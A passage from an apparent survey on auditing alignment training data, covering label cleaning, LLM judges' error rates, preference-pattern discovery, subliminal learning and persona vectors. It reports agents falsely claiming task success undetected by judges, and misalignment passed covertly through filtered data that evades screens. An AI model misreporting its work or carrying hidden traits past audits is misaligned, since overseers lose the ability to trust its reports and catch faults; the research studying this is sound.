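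The average rewards have no error bars either, and some of them change erratically. On HelpSteer2, removing the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps gave an average reward of 5.657, and removing 20% gave 6.534. That difference is slightly larger than the apparent harm from filtering with the judge on the same dataset. On HH and UltraFeedback, filtering with the judge raised the average reward by only about 0.1, which is too small to mean much from single training runs.

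The committee's gains on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF are more convincing because they are much larger and also appeared with other models. Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with four other base models, and removal by majority raised the average reward every time on those two datasets. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the reward in only three of eight cases. With Llama3-8B, removal by majority helped in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm.

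Even so, the gains don't seem to increase with the number of wrong labels removed. Every pair that the committee rejects unanimously is also rejected by the majority, and these pairs should be the clearest mistakes. Removing only these pairs should therefore give a score between those for no cleaning and removal by majority. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it instead gave 3.273, about half the score without cleaning.

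### Cleaning without looking at the labels

One of the simpler methods counts how many topic tags a model assigns to each prompt and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most. It never looks at the responses or the labels, so it can't detect a wrong label. These are its results with Llama3-8B and DPO:

| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
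| LLM judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Most prompt tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Tagging did better than the judge on three of the four datasets. It raised the average reward in 25 of the 32 combinations of dataset and algorithm, and did better than removal by committee majority in 12.

Complex prompts may be better training material. But the method also discarded more than 96% of HH. With one pass through the data and 64 pairs per step, that cuts DPO from about 2,500 steps to fewer than 100. The shorter training might have improved the score by itself.

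Yeh and Li did not include a control that removed the same number of random pairs. If that had helped just as much, the choice of pairs would not have mattered. Several studies of instruction data, however, have compared selection methods with random selection.

### Random selection

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, took 10,000 examples at a time from two large collections: OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million examples, and the English part of WildChat, with about 440,000. They compared six selection methods with five random draws from each. They considered outside judges such as GPT-4 too expensive at this scale and didn't test any. The closest method was SelectIT, in which language models, including the one to be trained, rate the examples from 1 to 5. The researchers also tried picking examples by length from each of many clusters of similar examples.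 These are the average benchmark scores:

| Collection and model | Five random draws | SelectIT | Picked by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0–59.3 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 51.6–54.0 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5–59.6 | 58.7 | 58.6 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2 | 55.5 |

SelectIT scored below the average of the random draws in all four cases. None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection, but the test compared only six benchmark scores per method, too few to detect a modest improvement. Selecting by length clearly helped Llama3-8B, but length is a weak indicator of whether an answer is right.

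Chance also affects the scores. Models trained on two random samples from the same collection could differ by more than two points, whereas TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk was 0.24 points. TuluTalk was much larger than those samples, so chance should affect its score less, but a single comparison can't show by how much.

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested selection by a judge, using the *AlpaGasus* method and DEITA. DEITA uses a trained scorer and skips examples too similar to those it has already picked. They trained LLaMA-7B on selections of up to 10,000 examples from four datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its advantage shrank as the selections grew. *AlpaGasus* also relies on scores but did not consistently beat random selection, so the variety of DEITA's selections may have mattered as much as its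 scorer.

The ranking of methods also depended on the benchmark. With the largest selections, methods that did better on AlpacaEval tended to do worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. If training gains measured how accurately a method finds faults, the ranking should not depend so much on the benchmark.

Diddee and Ippolito also trained models on random samples of the examples that no method had picked, and these models did worst in most of the tests. The methods may be better at avoiding the least useful examples than at finding the most useful ones.

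*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) supports judge-based filtering more directly. Llama-2-7B-Chat generally learned more from data filtered by DeepSeek-V3 than from randomly filtered data, although random filtering sometimes did as well at intermediate dataset sizes. Filtering may also help less when the original data are clean, because the judge has little to remove.

### Relevance and variety

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested selection methods on up to 5.8 million examples, again without an LLM judge. When 326,000 examples were selected to train Llama 2 7B for seven tasks at once, the model scored 47.5 with a random selection balanced across sources. It scored between 35.7 and 41.3 with methods based on how hard an example is for a model to predict.

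The best method, RDS+, scored 50.9. It picks examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to those of sample questions from the target tasks. This measures relevance, not correctness, so it could easily select a wrong answer to a relevant question. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that a later method of this kind picked 3.5 to 5% of two million examples, and that training on this subset slightly outperformed training on all of them.

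Ivison and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on selections from the much larger collection behind Tulu-3-SFT-Mix, each as big as the released mix. Models trained on random selections averaged about 74.7 on the seven tasks, compared with 76.1 for the RDS+ selection and 73.3 for the released mix. The seven tasks don't cover everything the mix's makers wanted from a model, such as safety, so the mix's lower score doesn't mean that it has more faults than a random selection.

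Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, investigated why random selection is so hard to beat. They compared it with selecting by five measures of difficulty on three question-answering datasets, and random selection was often the best method. They then grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how closely each selection matched the full dataset's distribution across the clusters. Random selection always matched best, and the trained model's accuracy tended to fall as the match worsened, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

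They also tried picking one random example from each cluster. On a varied sample of 50,000 Tulu 3 examples, this usually did better than plain random selection. On the question-answering datasets, they tried picking the hardest example in each cluster instead, which did not help. These experiments did not include a judge, but their results are consistent with the first version of TuluTalk, where selecting by rating left out many information-seeking examples.

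### Better answers can make worse training data

How useful data is for training also depends on the model being trained. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts, then trained five small models on each set of answers. The largest model in a family was often not the best teacher. Answers from Llama 3.1 70B worked better than those from the 405B version. Gemma 2 2B improved most when trained on answers from its own instruction-tuned version, one of the smallest models tested.

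In a separate comparison using other prompts, GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers. Its student averaged 5.7% on two benchmarks, compared with 16.2% for Qwen2.5-72B's student. This gap probably overstates how much less accurate GPT-4's answers were. The benchmarks used GPT models to compare answers, and the researchers suspect that these models favored longer answers than GPT-4's student had learned to give.

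Xu, Jiang and colleagues then tried to predict which answers would work best. They ranked the 20 teachers by the average score that a reward model gave to their answers, and compared this with the ranking after training. For three reward models, the average correlations were 0.57, 0.80 and 0.87. They improved the best of these to 0.89 by adjusting for how unfamiliar the answers were to the student:

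adjusted reward = average reward / (1 + 3 × average loss)

The loss is high when the student model predicts the answers poorly. The reward models were quite good at predicting training value. But GPT models scored the students, and may give higher scores for the same features as reward models do, including length and a polished style. The correlation could therefore be high even if neither the GPT models nor the reward models detected factual errors.

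Another experiment measured how much a reward model helps in choosing between answers from the same teacher. Gemma 2 9B wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained students on the highest-scoring answers, the lowest-scoring ones, or ordinary samples:

| Training answers | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Ordinary samples | 13.8 | 16.8 |
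| Lowest-scoring | 12.0 | 15.1 |

Training on the lowest-scoring answers did more harm than training on the highest-scoring ones did good. This fits Diddee and Ippolito's result for the examples that no method selected.

Stronger teachers sometimes produce better students. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's small models learned less from a stronger teacher during pretraining but benefited from one in post-training, the stage that uses alignment data. In a much narrower experiment, *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) found almost no correlation between nine teachers' test scores and their students' scores. The share of a teacher's output that passed a filter didn't reliably predict the student's success either. One student failed although 88% of its teacher's output had passed, while another succeeded with 22%.

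An answer's accuracy doesn't depend on which model is trained on it, so a measure that changes with the model can't be a measure of accuracy. Some researchers define quality as training value instead. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, did this when they compared four simple measures on two datasets. The best predictor of training value was the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt. A correct one-letter answer to a long multiple-choice question would score poorly on this ratio. They warn against using it as a universal filter because it could undervalue short answers that are correct and useful. Another limitation is that they trained each model only once.

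### What a training gain says about an audit

Suppose 100 of 1,000 preference labels are wrong, and two checks each catch 90 of them. The first check also flags 10 correct labels, and the second flags 210. These are the results if a developer removes everything they flag:

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset flagged | 10% | 30% |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 30% |
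| Wrong labels left | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 10 of 700 (1.4%) |

The cleaned datasets are almost equally good, so models trained on them would probably perform about the same, even though the second check gives a fault rate three times the true one. Training a model on the remaining data is a poor way to detect false flags, because losing some good examples usually does little harm.

Training a model on the filtered data is also a poor way to detect missed faults if they are rare. Finding or missing 100 examples of criminal advice in a dataset of 100,000 will hardly change the model's average score on ordinary prompts. A dataset can also be useful even when faults are common, as the Self-Instruct data was.

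For the same reasons, the best amount of data to remove doesn't indicate the fault rate. Yeh and Li found that removing 20 to 30% usually worked best, and they point out that this is close to the estimated share of wrong labels in HH. But when they removed the UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the average reward was lower than without cleaning at 10% and fell further with every increase up to 40%. If the best amount to remove matched the fault rate, this result would mean that UltraFeedback has no wrong labels.

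If removing the flagged examples improves the model more than removing the same number at random, over several training runs and with an unrelated scorer, then the flagged examples were probably less useful on average than the rest. This result justifies using the same check to clean similar data for a similar model, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged examples were faulty or how many faults the check missed.

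Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure a method's recall or false positive rate, because nobody knows which labels are right. They suggest building a dataset in which people have verified some of the labels.

Measuring sensitivity directly can be much simpler than training a model. In *DKL* (2026), people marked which question-answer pairs in a sample were badly formed. Llama 3.1 70B then rated pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed every pair that scored below 10, including about 71% of the pairs that people had marked. The same rule removed 31% of the full test set of 2,694 pairs. To estimate the true share of badly formed pairs from that 31%, an auditor would also need the judge's specificity.

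## Tests with known faults, and faults no single example shows

To measure what share of faults a grader catches, an auditor needs examples whose faults are already known. Few alignment datasets list their faults, so most of the evidence comes from exams, programming exercises and logic, where people can check the answers.

An early test used MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Dorner and colleagues measured how much hand-labelling a judge can save. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option was marked correct. They looked up the original source where they could.

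More than 9% of the 5,700 questions were faulty. Because the subjects differ in size, the researchers weighted the results and estimated that 6.49% of the whole exam, or about 900 questions, is faulty. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. Three annotators also checked five of the subjects with many errors. Their agreement on whether a question was faulty ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 1.0, so the reference labels are good but not perfect.

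Four language models then marked each question "ok" or "not ok". These are some results for the best of them, Claude 3 Opus:

| What the model received | Faulty questions found | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|
| A simple instruction | 27% | 27% |
| An instruction to reason first | 45% | 28% |
| Worked examples and an instruction to reason | 49% | 16% |
| A simple instruction and five Wikipedia passages | 83% | 17% |

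The paper gives an F1 score instead of precision. F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), so one can calculate precision from F1 and sensitivity. The published scores don't fit the formula exactly, probably because they are averages over subjects, so the result is rough.

Adding looked-up passages tripled the share of errors that Claude found, but about five in six of its flags were then wrong. If these averages held for the whole sample, Claude would have flagged around 40% of the questions when only about 9% were faulty. The same passages raised the share that GPT-4o found only from 29% to 35%. All four models are now far out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current judges.

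### Judges that pass too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 newer judges on a task closer to alignment data. Language models wrote comments to help high-school students fix their 366 faulty Python programs. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the comments from six of the models. About 7.5% of these comments were invalid, because they suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

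Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid comments. With 7.5% of comments invalid, these rates have the following consequences:

| Judge | Invalid comments caught | Valid comments passed | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge exactly at the two limits | 25% | 96% | 5.6% | 34% |
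| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 83.8% | 19.0% | 21% |

The first judge's flag rate is fairly close to the true rate, but only because its many misses and its false flags nearly cancel out. Gemini is better at distinguishing valid comments from invalid ones, but its flag rate is two and a half times the true rate.

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because the judges tended to miss the same ones. Rejecting a comment when any four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while still passing 95.5% of the valid comments. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. They also used human labels for five of the comment-writing models to estimate and correct for every judge's error rates, after which the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points. Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, this correction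 assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model's output.

Several other tests found that judges are too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, 60 to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared judges with human labels on whether responses respect human rights. Grok, Gemini and a model called Fanar all missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, and Fanar did so by 14 to 1 or more until it received examples. One judge's safety filter also blocked many assessments, disproportionately those of violations, so an auditor who drops unscored examples would lose many of the faults.

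LLM judges can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a systematic tendency among LLMs to reject correct code, so an auditor can't assume that the true fault rate is at least as high as a judge's flag rate.

Records of AI agents at work are a growing part of alignment data and are especially hard to judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could spot agents that claimed success without completing the task. Judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, so guessing gives 0.5. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, no judge scored above about 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification did not help.

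The judges seemed to treat a long, complicated series of actions as evidence that the agent had finished the job, even when those actions had changed nothing. They also rated honest failures as more suspicious than false claims of success, scoring 0.18 to 0.30 at telling the two apart. Filtering training data with such a judge would tend to keep examples of agents misreporting their results and discard examples of agents admitting failure.

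### A judge that finds most errors

The best result comes from a narrow task, translating English sentences into formal logic. "Every dog barks" should become "for every x, if x is a dog, then x barks". A common mistake is "for every x, x is a dog and x barks", which means that everything is a barking dog.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked two datasets of such translations. Developers use MALLS, a set of about 28,000 examples written by GPT-4, to train translation models. Its makers set aside 1,000 examples as human-checked, but the researchers reviewed the first 100 of these and found a wrong formula in 42. In FOLIO, 117 of 275 items were wrong (42.5%). The error rate per sentence is lower, because 73 of those items are stories of about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes a whole story wrong.

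Two reviewers trained in logic checked the items. They disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS ones, and settled these cases by discussion. That much disagreement matters little when 42% of a dataset is wrong, but it would make a fault rate of 1% hard to measure.

Gemma 4 31B then judged each formula as right, wrong or uncertain. It called only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas wrong. It passed around half of each dataset, and more than 97% of the formulas it passed were correct. If it passed exactly half of FOLIO, it missed at most 1.5 of the 42.5 errors in every 100 formulas. If "uncertain" counts as a flag, it therefore caught roughly 96% of the errors, and about 82% of the formulas it flagged were actually wrong.

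Gemma is newer than the judges in *Beyond Consensus*, but its task was also easier to judge. Each formula came with a list of the symbols it could use and their meanings, so the judge had a clear standard. Errors were unusually common too. If the error rate were 1%, only about 6% of the same judge's flags would be right.

Brunello and colleagues also used the judge to decide what people should check first. In a simulation with a perfect reviewer, the reviewer had to read 20% of FOLIO before 90% of it was correct, compared with 76% when reading in random order. For MALLS, the reviewer had to read 5% instead of 76%. But the judge also rewrote the formulas it flagged. Raising MALLS from 58% to 90% correct means fixing 32 items in every 100, and the reviewer read only five, so the judge's rewrites must account for at least 27 of the fixes. The result is impressive for curation, but much of the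 reduction in reading comes from the judge's repairs, which don't make it easier to estimate how many errors there were. When the researchers applied the method to a dataset that was already correct, it damaged up to 5% of the formulas.

### Finding patterns in people's choices

Even a perfect judge of single examples would miss faults that exist only across a dataset. Suppose annotators usually prefer direct answers over clarifying questions. Each choice may be reasonable, but a model trained on thousands of them may learn never to ask for clarification. To find such a pattern, the auditor has to compare many pairs, ideally without having to guess in advance what to look for.

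Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for this that works in three steps.

First, the method computes an embedding of each response in a pair and subtracts one from the other. The difference contains information about how the responses differ, but people can't read it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a few reusable parts, called features:

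difference ≈ z₁ × feature 1 + z₂ × feature 2 + … + z₃₂ × feature 32

On average, only four of the 32 values of z are nonzero. A positive value means the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to capture one recognizable difference, such as the use of emojis. This step doesn't use the preference labels.

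Second, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. It repeats this several times with different pairs. GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs and decides which response better fits each description. The method keeps the best description if the verdicts for it correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Third, a regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that people choose a response:

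P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β × z + γ × difference in length)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Including length prevents a feature from looking popular merely because it goes along with longer responses. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to read.

They applied the method to seven datasets: HH, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 preference mix, votes from LMArena (the website earlier called Chatbot Arena), Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and two collections of conversations about values, PRISM and Community Alignment. These are some of the features they found:

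| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 | 23% |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
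| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

Some datasets contradict each other. Jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH. HH's annotators preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's visitors voted against refusals more strongly than against any other feature. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a model trained on such a mix gets conflicting signals that auditing each dataset separately would not reveal.

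The sustainability result shows that a feature's name isn't enough to explain why annotators disfavored it. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically center or left. Their choices were sensible, but a reward model could learn from them to penalize sustainability even where a user asks about it.

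The first two steps also show what a model can't learn from a dataset. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels contain no information about formality. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instructions, but PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. PRISM took responses from 21 models, and Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values. A developer can check for these gaps before paying anyone to label the pairs.

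### The votes against refusals

In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A reader who saw only one of these votes might dismiss it as one person's annoyance, but training a model on all of them discourages it from refusing.

To measure the damage, Movva and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 3B reward model on the LMArena votes. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, it picked the right response only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its other scores stayed within the margin of error.

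This is the "37%" safety gain in the paper's summary, meaning 37 percentage points. The gain is large for so few changed labels, but the reward model still did far worse than the best ones, which score about 97%. The experiment also didn't test an assistant trained with that reward model.

Whether these votes are faulty depends on their purpose. They accurately record what visitors liked, which is what a popularity ranking needs. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's ranking with the flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

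### What the features leave out

The features explain only part of people's choices. Predictions from the features had an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing. Of those explanations, 60% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features that were not active.

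The method is also unsuitable for finding false statements, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, partly for this reason. The same weakness limits DS2.

Language models do much of the interpretation. The autoencoder needs no language model beyond the embedding model to find a feature, but GPT-5 names the feature and GPT-5-mini checks the name. If both miss the same aspect of the responses, the name can be misleading. The descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the features, and about 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed the significance test. A language model also matched the annotators' explanations to the features, and GPT-5-mini labelled the pairs used to compare datasets.

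In a smaller human check, three outside researchers rated 47 of the features that predicted preferences, and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful. These ratings show that the descriptions make sense, but not that they match the data. Movva and colleagues recommend treating each description as a starting point and reading pairs with strong, moderate and weak values of the feature.

### Summarizing preferences as rules

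An earlier method relies on language models even more. Constitutional AI starts from written principles and has a model label responses accordingly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way and derive principles from existing labels:

1. A language model sees one labelled pair at a time and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
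2. The method groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to many pairs, choosing the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
5. The method keeps the principles that best reproduce the original labels.

The researchers tested the method on small datasets with known rules, including one in which the preferred response always favored cats over dogs, green over blue, or lemon over raspberry ice cream. The method often recovered principles close to the real ones. They also reversed all the labels in a set of human preferences. GPT-4o's choices matched only 27% of the reversed labels by default, but 66% when it followed principles derived from other pairs in the set. The method can therefore detect preferences that differ from the model's default choices, though far from completely.

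They used GPT-4o-mini to test suspicious principles on about 13,000 real preferences. "Select the response that is overly lengthy" matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM; 50% would mean no preference. A principle favoring numbered lists matched 72% of the relevant choices in PRISM but applied to only 18% of the pairs.

Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that quite different sets of principles may fit those choices equally well. A short list of principles also can't reproduce every choice. A further problem for audits is that a language model both suggests and tests the principles, so a pattern it doesn't notice in individual pairs never becomes a candidate.

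Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features or principles per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the LMArena preference for unsafe responses, and its principles were generally broader. But when both sets were tested together on PKU-SafeRLHF, eight of its principles remained significant, compared with four of the features. An auditor could reasonably use both methods.

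### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Both methods look for differences that people can understand. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a dataset can change a model's behavior without containing any difference of that kind. Their basic experiment went as follows:

1. Take a model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
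3. Discard any output that isn't a plain list of numbers in the required format.
4. Fine-tune the original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining lists. This is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student chose owls much more often than before, although it had trained only on numbers. The control students trained on numbers the original model produced without the instruction. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoned through math problems instead of listing numbers.

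Harmful behavior also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers kept only its mathematics solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on them still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not. In a similar experiment with number data, the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned.

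The researchers then looked for the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, and they put examples in a model's prompt to see if it would pick up the traits. Neither method reliably detected them. The researchers also read many examples themselves and found nothing.

The most important condition is that the teacher and student start from the same base model. Data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. This suggests that the numbers contain statistical patterns that affect only closely related models, rather than a hidden meaning to do with owls, which an unrelated model should also have been able to learn.

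Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that fits this explanation. If the student and teacher have the same initial parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. The proof covers only that one step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after ordinary training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that students only sometimes inherit the teacher's trait. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. It studied open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show either the teacher's trait or a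 related one, so testing a student only for the teacher's known traits could miss a change. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favorite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further research.

These results don't fit the usual idea of a fault rate, because no single list of numbers is faulty and the same dataset may be harmless for one model and harmful for another. An auditor therefore needs to know which model wrote the data and which model will train on it. The risk is greatest when the two are closely related, as when Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on answers from its own instruction-tuned version.

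### Reading a model's activations

Auditors can also check data by looking at what happens inside a model when it processes the data. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find the internal pattern that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. A program generates prompts that make a model flatter the user and prompts that make it do the opposite. The difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of responses is a direction, like the one Fein and colleagues used to correct for length.

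The method screens training data by measuring how much an example's activations differ from the model's usual ones along that direction, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the projection difference. A high value suggests that the model would have to shift toward the trait to imitate the example.

Anthropic tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples with high values, examples with low values, and random examples. For evil behavior, flattery and made-up facts, the models trained on high-value examples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones. Training on low-value examples usually had the opposite effect.

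They then had a language model remove every example that openly showed the trait, and the pattern remained, so the activations had identified harmful examples that the judge had passed. Some of these examples wouldn't look suspicious to a person either. Requests for romantic role-play tended to promote flattery. Answers to vague questions tended to promote made-up facts, possibly because the model was learning to fill in details that the user never gave.

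Unlike PrefCleanBench, this experiment had a random control. But it doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the million conversations promote each trait. The models were also small (seven and eight billion parameters).

An ordinary fault can also have an unexpected effect. When Anthropic's researchers trained a model on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, it became more prone to evil behavior, flattery and made-up facts. An audit would correctly list those examples as arithmetic errors without showing that they could cause this damage.

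The main limitation of persona vectors is that the auditor has to name the trait first. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight vectors to compare two kinds of training data that taught a model the same seven false facts. Only the flattery vector distinguished the two kinds for every fact, and the paper says the same signal is unlikely in data written differently. It also notes that the method can't flag problems nobody has anticipated, which are the ones that matter most when screening unfamiliar data.

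Two findings from late 2026 suggest that such problems are a practical concern. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that data with little effect on its own can become harmful when combined with other data. Approving each source separately is therefore not enough, and developers also need to test the model trained on the final mix.
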